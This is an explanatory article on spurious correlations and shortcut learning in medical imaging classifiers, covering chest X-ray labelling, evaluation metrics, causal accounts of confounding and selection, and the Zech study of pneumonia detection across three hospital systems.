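# Spurious correlations in medical data from imaging artifacts, demographics and co-occurring conditions

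## How a diagnostic classifier learns from hospital images

A spurious correlation in medical data links a diagnosis to a feature that is not a sign of the disease. It holds in one dataset but may not hold elsewhere. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs in chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained computer models on what remained. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, yet the models still scored a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it at least 74 times in 100.

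Associations of this kind arise from the ordinary running of a hospital: which patients it admits, which machine takes the image, what treatment came first (a chest drain, for example) and what the radiologist writes down. Deciding which of them are spurious requires a causal argument. Models come to use them, and the usual test does not detect this, because of the way researchers train and test classifiers.

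### Images and labels

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes an image, as a grid of pixel brightness values, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each finding on a fixed list. Many of these programs are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image in successive layers and combine the results. Many studies use one such design, DenseNet-121. Training adjusts the network's millions of numerical weights until its scores agree with the labels on a large set of example images.

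Dataset builders usually get those labels by running software over radiologists' reports, rather than by having doctors label the images. Hospitals hold hundreds of thousands of X-rays, each with a report that a radiologist wrote in the course of care. The software searches the reports for the names of findings, then applies grammatical rules to tell "pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung) from "no pneumothorax" and "cannot exclude pneumothorax". A finding that the report does not mention generally counts as absent, so the label depends on what the radiologist chose to write.

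Three public collections of chest X-rays got their labels this way. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) drew on the archive of the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. The first release had 108,948 images and eight findings; the extended version, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images and 14 findings. Wang, Peng and colleagues tested how well the software's output matched the reports, not the images, using 900 reports that two annotators had marked by hand. About 94% of the findings the software extracted were right, and it caught about 94% of those in the text.

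Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, released 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Each of the 14 labels can be positive, negative or "uncertain", which is used when the radiologist's report hedges. In the training data, 15,658 studies are labelled uncertain for pneumonia and only 4,576 positive. For the final test, Irvin and colleagues used 500 studies that five radiologists had labelled by consensus. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the 377,110 images in MIMIC-CXR, all from patients admitted to the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Johnson and colleagues labelled the images with two programs that read the radiology reports, one of them CheXpert's.

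The standard source of skin lesion images is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which pools magnified photographs of moles and other lesions from clinics in several countries. The training set for its 2020 competition has 33,126 images of about 2,000 patients. These labels are more reliable, at least for cancers, because a pathologist confirmed every malignant lesion under the microscope. Benign labels could also be based on expert agreement or follow-up over time.

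### What lowers the loss

Training needs a number, called the loss, for how far the scores are from the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For one image and one finding, with label *y* (1 if present, 0 if absent) and score *p*, it is

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If the label is positive, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program reduces the loss by gradient descent. It averages the loss over a batch of images, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that average, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch.

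The loss depends only on the score *p* and the label *y*. The image affects the loss only through *p*, so any pattern in the pixels that moves *p* towards *y* lowers the loss, whether the pattern is a shadow on the lung or a letter in the corner of the film. X-ray machines burn text into the image. Johnson and colleagues, who removed dates and patient identifiers from MIMIC-CXR, mention text that names the patient's location in the hospital, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit. If patients in that unit have pneumonia more often than other patients do, the text "MICU" helps to predict pneumonia.

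Researchers adapt the loss to their data, but these changes add no information about which pixels matter. In one variant, Irvin and colleagues left the uncertain labels out of the sum. Wang and colleagues had few positive labels (fewer than 1% of their X-rays had one for pneumonia), so they multiplied the loss on positive labels by (*P* + *N*)/*P* and the loss on negative labels by (*P* + *N*)/*N*, where *P* and *N* are the numbers of each in the batch. These weights only alter how much each case counts. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, an error on a positive counts ten times and an error on a negative 1.1 times. Without the weights, their network ranked pneumonia cases above others in 52 of 100 pairs, which is close to guessing. Adding the weights raised this to 63.

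*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes two features of training that favour an easy pattern over the right one. With cross-entropy loss, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, because the loss is then already low and the weights change little. Gradient descent also tends towards simple functions. A printed letter can therefore be easier to learn than pneumonia, because the letter has the same shape in every image while pneumonia varies. Researchers usually start with weights from earlier training on other images, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in a large pre-trained model can spread to the many classifiers that people build on it.

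The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. They used the term to cover several problems that already had names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. They also describe an experiment in which rats, which have poor colour vision, seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

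In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) observe that machine-learning papers describe the same phenomenon as shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders or Clever Hans behaviour, but it helps to distinguish the first three terms. A spurious correlation exists in a dataset whether or not anyone trains a model on the data. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on. A confounder is a variable, such as the hospital, that is associated with both the image's appearance and the diagnosis, and it is often the source of the spurious correlation.

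### Measures of performance

To turn a score into a decision, researchers choose a threshold above which the model flags the finding. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with pneumonia, and the model flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Three measures follow:

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags: 80/100, or 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged: 810/900, or 0.90.
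- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct: 80/170, or 0.47.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 20 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 16 patients correctly and 98 incorrectly, so its positive predictive value drops to 0.14.

Most of this literature reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which needs no threshold. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving all four scores keeps their order and leaves the AUC at 0.75, but at a threshold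 of 0.5 the model, which used to flag both diseased patients, now flags nobody.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset, set its decision thresholds on NIH data and applied it to X-rays from Stanford. For edema, which is fluid in the lung tissue, the AUC at Stanford was still above 0.82, but sensitivity fell from 0.424 to 0.008, with the network detecting only one of 121 cases. Even on the NIH test images, where the network's average AUC was 0.847, only 36% of its flags were correct.

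### Internal and external tests

An internal test uses unseen cases from the sources that supplied the training data, while an external test uses cases from other sources. Internal tests are more common because they don't require a second hospital. Researchers shuffle the dataset, train on most of it and hold back the rest. For ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues used about 70% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They split the data by patient rather than by image, so that no patient's X-rays appeared in more than one set. Johnson and colleagues count only 30,805 patients for the dataset's 112,120 images, so without this precaution a network might score well by recognising patients it had already seen.

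Randomly splitting the images into training and test sets does not remove a pattern that runs through the whole collection. Suppose that half of a hospital's X-rays bear a certain mark, and that 80% of the marked ones show pneumonia, compared with 10% of the rest. After a random split, those percentages are about the same in both sets. A model that looks only for the mark will then reach a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.82 on both. Those are respectable figures, but the same model would do no better than chance at a hospital where the mark had no connection with pneumonia.

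Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position. The network could also have solved the original task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures with the original arrangement could have shown which of these three rules it was using.

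In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) argue that scanners and their settings leave traces in hospital images, and that these traces are spread equally over training and test cases. Their network for MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of 0.85 on held-out Boston images and 0.73 on CheXpert images from Stanford. They then retrained it on Boston images with the pixels shuffled, which destroys the anatomy and leaves only the overall mix of bright and dark. It still reached 0.63 on shuffled Boston images. Some of that mix may reflect disease, since fluid whitens a lung, but what the network learned from it did not help on shuffled Stanford images, where it scored 0.50, the same as chance.

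The PadChest models' scores also came from an internal test, on a fifth of the collection that Sourget and colleagues had held back. A simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the pixels outside the lungs must have contained more information than those three facts, though the experiment cannot show what it was. Some of what lies outside the lungs is also relevant to diagnosis. An enlarged heart is a finding in its own right, and fluid around the lungs may extend past the blacked-out area. When Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of the retina, removing the optic disc, which clinicians examine for glaucoma, the AUC was roughly at chance, as one would hope (0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask).

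An external test can expose a correlation specific to one source and is a much better check, but its result needs interpretation because hospitals differ in their patients and labels as well as their shortcuts. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the average AUC over the shared findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. They attributed the rise to cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi ones. Such an improvement could easily hide a loss from a shortcut that no longer works. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that an external test also fails if the second source contains the same shortcut.

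Without outside data, picking the model with the best internal score helps little, because models with similar accuracy on held-out cases can differ substantially on data from elsewhere, sometimes when only the random starting point of training has changed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats this as a reason to require stronger evidence for claims that one medical imaging model is better than another. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it.

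## When a correlation in medical data counts as spurious

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious, so anyone testing a classifier for shortcuts has to decide which correlations to look for. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that two quantities move together by chance or because a third drives them both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, so changing the tide would not brighten the night. The correlation is still dependable enough that a model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

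Few machine-learning researchers use the statistical definition. Of the 287 papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang classified, only 12 used a causal criterion. More often, a correlation was called spurious because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do social or ethical harm (80) or would not be used by a human (53). Some papers used more than one criterion, and the criteria can conflict. For example, a disease might produce a faint texture in the lung that no radiologist has ever noticed. A model that relies on the texture would be using a correlation that no human uses, but it would still be detecting the disease.

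Applying a formal definition still requires judgement. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. But the attribute does predict the label within the dataset, or no model would learn to use it. "Non-predictive" must mean that the attribute doesn't predict the label in other data, or that it predicts the label for the wrong reason.

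Under the working definition, a feature in a medical image is spurious if it is not a sign of the disease and its link to the disease may not hold elsewhere. A sign is a change that the disease itself makes in the body, such as the shadow of an infected lung. A spurious link can still be causal. For example, a pneumothorax causes a doctor to insert a chest drain, which then appears on the X-ray, but a model that looks for drains is no use for finding an untreated pneumothorax.

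Chance associations and data leakage can both look like spurious correlations. A chance association comes from having too few cases. If seven of ten pneumonia patients happen to wear a necklace, the pattern will fade as more patients arrive, and testing on held-out cases will usually reveal it. A correlation that comes from the way a hospital works will persist however many cases the hospital adds. Data leakage is a fault in the experiment that lets information about the test cases into training, for example because the same patient is in both sets. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) mentions a slower form, in which researchers reuse one test set through many rounds of development until its results become too optimistic. Separating the cases properly fixes leakage but does not remove a spurious correlation.

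Confounding and selection bias are two of the mechanisms that produce spurious correlations.

### Three causal structures

Castro and colleagues describe these mechanisms with causal diagrams. An arrow from A to B means that changing A, with all else held constant, would change the probability of B. To decide which way the arrow runs between an image and its label, they ask whether editing the image would have changed the label. Retouching a photograph of a mole would not alter a biopsy result, so when the label comes from a biopsy, the arrow runs from the disease to the image. If the label is a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", the arrow runs from the image to the label, because retouching the photograph would alter the verdict. The direction is harder to determine for labels taken from radiology reports, because the radiologist may also have known the results of blood tests or other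 examinations.

Confounding occurs when two things are correlated because they share a cause. For example, a hospital's scanner affects how its images look, and the hospital's location and specialties affect which diseases its patients have, so the look of the image predicts the disease although neither causes the other. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates confounding with deafness and bladder cancer, which are associated because both become more common with age. Among people of the same age, the association disappears.

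The way patients are selected into a dataset can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have pneumonia and 1,000 have a pacemaker. The two are unrelated, so 100 people have both. The hospital X-rays everyone who has either, plus 900 of the 8,100 people who have neither. Of the 1,000 X-rays that show a pacemaker, 100 (10%) are from patients with pneumonia, compared with 900 (50%) of the 1,800 X-rays without one. A pacemaker is therefore strong evidence against pneumonia in the hospital's images, even though the two are unrelated in the town.

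Selection creates a spurious correlation only when it depends on both the diagnosis and something visible in the image. According to Castro and colleagues, selection on the image alone does not change the relation between image and diagnosis, while selection on the diagnosis alone changes how common the disease is in the data. They regard random selection as rare in practice. For instance, a collection of biopsied moles contains only moles that looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

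Some spurious correlations arise from a consequence of the diagnosis. The disease leads to a decision about care, which then affects the image, as when a patient is given a chest drain. Comparing patients within a single hospital would remove confounding by hospital, but it does not help here because the disease leads to the same kind of treatment in every hospital. Comparing patients who have had the same treatment does help, because if they all have a drain, its presence cannot distinguish the sick from the healthy.

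Jones and colleagues give a general test for whether a dataset invites shortcuts. They divide the content of an image into *X*<sub>Z</sub>, the changes that the disease produces, and *X*<sub>A</sub>, the features that reveal which group the patient belongs to. The group may be an age band or a sex, but it may also be a hospital, in which case traces of the scanner's settings are part of *X*<sub>A</sub>. With *Y* as the label, the dataset is free of bias if, among the patients selected,

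*P*(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>, *X*<sub>A</sub>) = *P*(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>).

The equation means that once the disease changes are known, the group features add nothing to the prediction. It fails if the group is linked to how common the disease is, how it looks or how it is labeled. For each kind of link, Jones and colleagues give one case where a model should use the group features and one where it should not.

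| The group is linked to | A link the model should use | A link it should not use |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups differ in their access to skin clinics, which distorts how common skin cancer appears to be in each |
| How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than others |
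| How the disease gets its label | Doctors take age into account when telling osteoporosis from similar diseases | Labelling software reads reports in some languages less accurately |

The two cases in each row can produce the same pattern in the data. No statistical analysis of the images and labels alone can tell them apart, so the researcher has to know how the data came about.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

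In December 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, published a study in which they trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans. Neither habit could leave a sign in the image. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) describes the design. Hill and colleagues used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients, all taken in the same standard position with the knees bent. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of worn knee joints that the US National Institutes of Health funded at five clinical sites. The labels came from what patients reported about their diet when they enrolled. The researchers trained a separate ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, for each label. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

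Hill and colleagues attributed these results to variables such as the clinical site and the make of X-ray machine. Modest differences between sites would be enough to produce them. For example, if 60% of patients avoided beans at one site and 30% at another of equal size, a model that identified only the site would have an AUC of 0.65 in predicting bean avoidance.

According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, when the researchers removed variables such as the site or the manufacturer, the networks picked up other patterns. A network could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

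The implausible labels make this a good experiment. With a real disease, a good score might come from real signs of it, and it is hard to show otherwise. A knee contains no sign of a dislike of beans, so any AUC reliably above 0.5 must come from something else, such as the equipment or the patient's sex. Men tend to have larger knees than women and to drink more beer, so part of the beer result may reflect sex, and that association would hold in many other places.

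A network trained to detect arthritis could use the same cues, but the study does not show how much it would rely on them, since it would also have real signs of arthritis to learn from. In related work on X-rays, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed significantly between clinical centres, so a model could predict outcomes partly by recognising the centre.

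### Four conditions for harm

A spurious correlation lowers a model's performance in use only if all of the following hold:

1. The feature is associated with the label in the training data.
2. The feature can be read from the image.
3. The model uses it.
4. The association is different where the model is deployed.

Each condition can hold without the next. If a clinic prints the request forms for its sickest patients on red paper, the colour of the form predicts disease but leaves no trace on the X-ray. However, it is risky to assume that a variable leaves no trace, since few people would have guessed that a knee X-ray reveals the year it was taken.

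A model can also encode a feature without using it to make predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pre-trained models, warns that decoding the scanner or hospital from a model's internal representation does not show that its predictions depend on that information. Hill and colleagues gave the same caution about their result on the year. In experiments on age, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found that the amount of information a model encoded was a poor predictor of how much it used that information. Müller and Berens found that models' reliance on a shortcut also depended on the degree of confounding in the training data.

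Using a spurious feature can improve a model's predictions as long as the association stays the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a trade-off between a regression model's reliance on spurious features and its error on new data from the same distribution, so some reliance can reduce that error. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients may therefore see no problem until the association changes, for example when it replaces its scanner.

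These conditions concern average performance. Even when nothing has changed, a model that relies on drains will miss patients with an untreated pneumothorax, and a good average can hide those misses. If the model is meant to find untreated cases, its intended patients already differ from those it was trained on, so the fourth condition holds even at the same hospital.

### The argument for ignoring the feature

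Many attempts to correct shortcuts rest on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The feature is not a sign of the disease.
2. Its association with the diagnosis comes from local circumstances and will be absent where the model is deployed.
3. There, once the real signs are known, the feature adds no information about the diagnosis.
4. A prediction that varies with an uninformative feature has a larger error than the same prediction with that variation averaged out.
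5. Developers can remove the model's reliance on the feature without losing the real signs.
6. The model should therefore ignore the feature.

The claim about error is a theorem. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about software that chooses between algorithms and not about medicine, gives a short proof. Let *h* be the model's prediction and *y* the true outcome, and let *h̄* be the average of *h* over the values of the spurious feature, with the real signs held fixed. The expected squared error in deployment is then

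E[(*h* − *y*)²] = E[(*h̄* − *y*)²] + E[(*h* − *h̄*)²].

The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes. It cannot be negative, so removing it never increases the expected error. Suppose that some patients' real signs imply a 60% chance of pneumonia, and that a model gives them a score of 0.8 if their X-ray bears a certain mark and 0.4 if it doesn't. If half of them have the mark and it is no longer related to pneumonia, the expected squared error is 0.28. A model that gave them all 0.6 would have an error of 0.24.

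The proof requires that, in deployment, the feature add no information beyond what the real signs provide. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* acknowledges that features whose meaning shifts often keep some valid information, and the proof applies only to the part that has lost its relation to the outcome. Suppose 80% of marked X-rays and 10% of unmarked ones showed pneumonia at the first hospital, while at the second the figures are 40% and 20%. The mark is still somewhat informative at the second hospital, but the model gives it too much weight. The ideal correction would reduce that weight rather than set it to zero.

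Developers also probably cannot remove a feature cleanly. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that forcing a model to give the same output across scanners or groups may remove a shortcut, suppress a real difference in how the disease behaves, or do both. Jones and colleagues suspect that this explains some failures of correction methods. In one benchmark, researchers had turned some pictures of everyday objects grey, and training a network to ignore the difference made it worse at recognising the objects, possibly because removing the colour had changed how the objects themselves looked.

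### Age as a predictor

Age is the hardest case for this argument. It is not a sign of any particular disease, and a network can estimate it from an X-ray, but it does change the risk of many diseases. A doctor who takes it into account is following Bayes' rule:

odds of disease after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is in a diseased patient than in a healthy one. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients aged 80 and 2% of patients aged 40, and a certain shadow has a likelihood ratio of 8. The shadow raises the odds of disease from 0.25 to 2 for the older patient, a probability of 67%, and from 0.02 to 0.16 for the younger one, a probability of 14%. The two images may look the same, but the correct probabilities differ, and a model that ignored age would be wrong about both patients.

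Jones and colleagues treat age this way when the task is to predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether the link would still exist in an imagined unbiased setting where the model will be used. Older people would still have a higher risk of Alzheimer's there, so they want the model to extract age from the scan, and they suggest supplying age separately if the model cannot do so accurately. Castro and colleagues recommend giving a model the patient's age alongside the image when the age mix differs between study sites, because this removes one source of mismatch between the sites.

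Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, examine what happens when a network is prevented from encoding age at all. If the network's internal representation has the same distribution in every age group, its predictions do too, so it must flag the same share of young and old patients. They cite a theorem that, under this constraint, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference in disease prevalence between them. If the disease affects 20% of one group and 2% of the other, the two error rates would add up to at least 18 percentage points, even if the images allowed a perfect diagnosis.

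A weaker constraint requires the representation to match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows the disease to be more common in some groups than in others. Petersen and colleagues also object to this constraint, because if older patients tend to have more severe disease, the network can make the distributions match only by giving a mild case in one group the same representation as a severe case in another.

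Age becomes a shortcut when its association with the disease reflects how the dataset was assembled. Suppose the figures of 20% and 2% arose because the researchers took their healthy cases from a younger population, and the disease affects 5% of patients at either age in the clinic where they deploy the model. The correct probability after seeing the shadow is then 30% for everyone. The model gives 67% for the older patient and 14% for the younger one because it still uses the dataset's rates of 20% and 2% as its starting odds.

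Both kinds of association can be present in one dataset. Brown and colleagues treat the effect of age on a model as the sum of a biological part, which may improve its predictions, and a shortcut. They define a shortcut as any effect of the attribute that changes fairness, meaning equal performance across groups, without considerably improving performance. The user judges what counts as considerable. The definition is practical because it doesn't require a complete causal diagram, but it depends heavily on the test data, since a shortcut can considerably improve performance on an internal test and so not meet the definition.

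Sound use of age also has drawbacks. With a threshold of 50%, the model in the example flags the 80-year-old and not the 40-year-old, so it makes fewer errors overall but misses more of the young patients who are ill. Brown and colleagues raise a similar concern that a shortcut is especially likely to fail men with breast cancer and people with dark skin who have melanoma. Age can also be counted twice if a score already includes it and the doctor then adjusts for it, which makes the result too high for the old and too low for the young. A hospital might reasonably prefer a score that reflects only the image, provided somebody then combines it with the patient's age.

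### Stable associations

If a model is allowed to use age, it is not obvious why it should ignore all other information that is not a sign of disease. For instance, the intensive-care label "MICU" on an X-ray is probably some evidence of pneumonia in most hospitals that print it.

In a comparison by Nastl and Hardt across 16 datasets, models that used every available variable did better than models restricted to plausible causes of the outcome, both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to hidden confounding, in which something unmeasured affects both the inputs and the outcome and varies from place to place. A variable that does not cause the outcome can still be useful if it carries information about the unmeasured factor. In the paper's illustration, the outcome rises with the input in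 every location, but a model fitted to the pooled data predicts that it falls. Adding a variable that carries information about the hidden factor improves the predictions in new locations.

These datasets were tables of named variables, where a developer can inspect each column and decide whether to include it, but an image classifier doesn't come with a list of variables to review.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes a way for a model to use features whose association with the label changes between environments. It calls these features unstable, and calls a feature stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment. At a new site, the model first makes predictions from the stable features alone, then uses those predictions as provisional labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the label there. With enough unlabelled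 data, this can work even if the stable features predict only slightly better than chance. The guarantee holds only if the two kinds of feature are independent of each other among cases with the same diagnosis at the same site. A scanner that changes how a tumour looks would violate that condition. Reddy and colleagues note that ordinary training remained competitive with the method on a real medical dataset.

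Developers rarely know which associations are stable. Data from one hospital cannot show this, and an association that holds at three hospitals may not hold at a fourth. Jones and colleagues stress that opposing causal accounts can fit the same dataset equally well. Bell and Wang observe that no model generalises to every possible distribution, so every correlation would be spurious if it had to hold everywhere. They also note that researchers seldom specify which distributions they have in mind. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore a claim about particular places and patients, and it is incomplete until researchers specify which ones.

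Deciding whether a correlation is spurious takes information from outside the images. Castro and colleagues advise researchers to reconstruct how the dataset was created, including who was eligible, which machines took the images and what rules the annotators followed. A large body of epidemiology from many countries also supports the link between age and Alzheimer's disease. No comparable evidence exists for the letters "MICU", which stop predicting anything once a hospital renames the unit or buys a machine that does not print them.

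## Differences between hospitals and scanners

A hospital or scanner becomes a predictor of disease when its images have a recognisable signature and its patients have the disease more or less often than other patients in the dataset. The signature can come from the machine's hardware, from the software that processes and compresses the image, or from markers that staff place in the field of view. Recorded disease rates can differ because a hospital attracts sicker patients, because a machine serves a particular ward, or because hospitals label their images by different rules.

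### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied whether networks trained on X-rays generalise to other hospitals, which they believed no one had done before. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | X-rays labelled pneumonia |
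|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also more liberal, because the labelling software counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

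The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH images, another on the Mount Sinai images and a third on both. They kept all of Indiana's images for external testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
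| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on its internal test and 0.815 at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), but the whole interval lies below 0.931.

When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. The AUC on the combined images can be higher than either because it includes pairs in which the diseased patient comes from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other. A network can rank most of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

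A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

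Even a single hospital can contain several sources of images. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Other researchers have identified scanners from hip X-rays.

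### How much the hospital alone predicts

The AUC of a model that knows only the hospital follows from the number of diseased and healthy cases at each one. Let *p* be the share of all diseased cases that come from the hospital with the higher disease rate, and *q* the share of all healthy cases that come from there. The model gives every image from that hospital the same high score and every other image the same low score. Now draw one diseased and one healthy case at random:

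- With probability *p*(1 − *q*), the diseased case comes from the high-rate hospital and the healthy case from the other. The model ranks them correctly.
- With probability (1 − *p*)*q*, the reverse happens and the model ranks them wrongly.
- With probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), both come from the same hospital. The scores are tied, and a tie counts as half.

Adding the correct pairs to half the ties gives

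AUC = *p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = ½(1 + *p* − *q*).

Mount Sinai and the NIH together had 15,868 X-rays labelled with pneumonia, of which 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, so *p* is 0.915. Of the 138,648 without pneumonia, 27,881 came from Mount Sinai, so *q* is 0.201. A model that uses only the hospital to predict pneumonia therefore has an AUC of ½(1 + 0.915 − 0.201), or 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran such a model on their test images and got 0.861. On the same combined test, the network trained on NIH images got 0.773 and the one trained at Mount Sinai got 0.862.

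The same arithmetic accounts for the 0.931. Suppose a network ranks all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images, and ranks patients within each hospital as well as the combined network did. Knowing the hospital is enough for it to rank 73.1% of all pairs correctly. Another 18.4% of pairs are within Mount Sinai, where it ranks 80.5% correctly, and 6.8% are within the NIH, where it ranks 73.3% correctly. The total is 0.929, almost exactly what the combined network achieved. The match does not prove that the network worked this way, since more severe pneumonia at Mount Sinai could also have made pairs from different hospitals easy to rank.

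Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had 1,000 patients with pneumonia, split differently between the hospitals. They also made the pneumonia rate equal for men and women. In the table below, the AUC for the hospital alone comes from the formula, and the other AUCs are the networks' results.

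| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external AUCs were nearly the same. As the rates moved apart, the internal AUC rose by up to 0.16 and the AUC at Indiana fell. The internal gains are much larger than chance would explain. The losses at Indiana are less certain because it had only 39 cases, though all four unequal sets gave a lower AUC there than the equal one.

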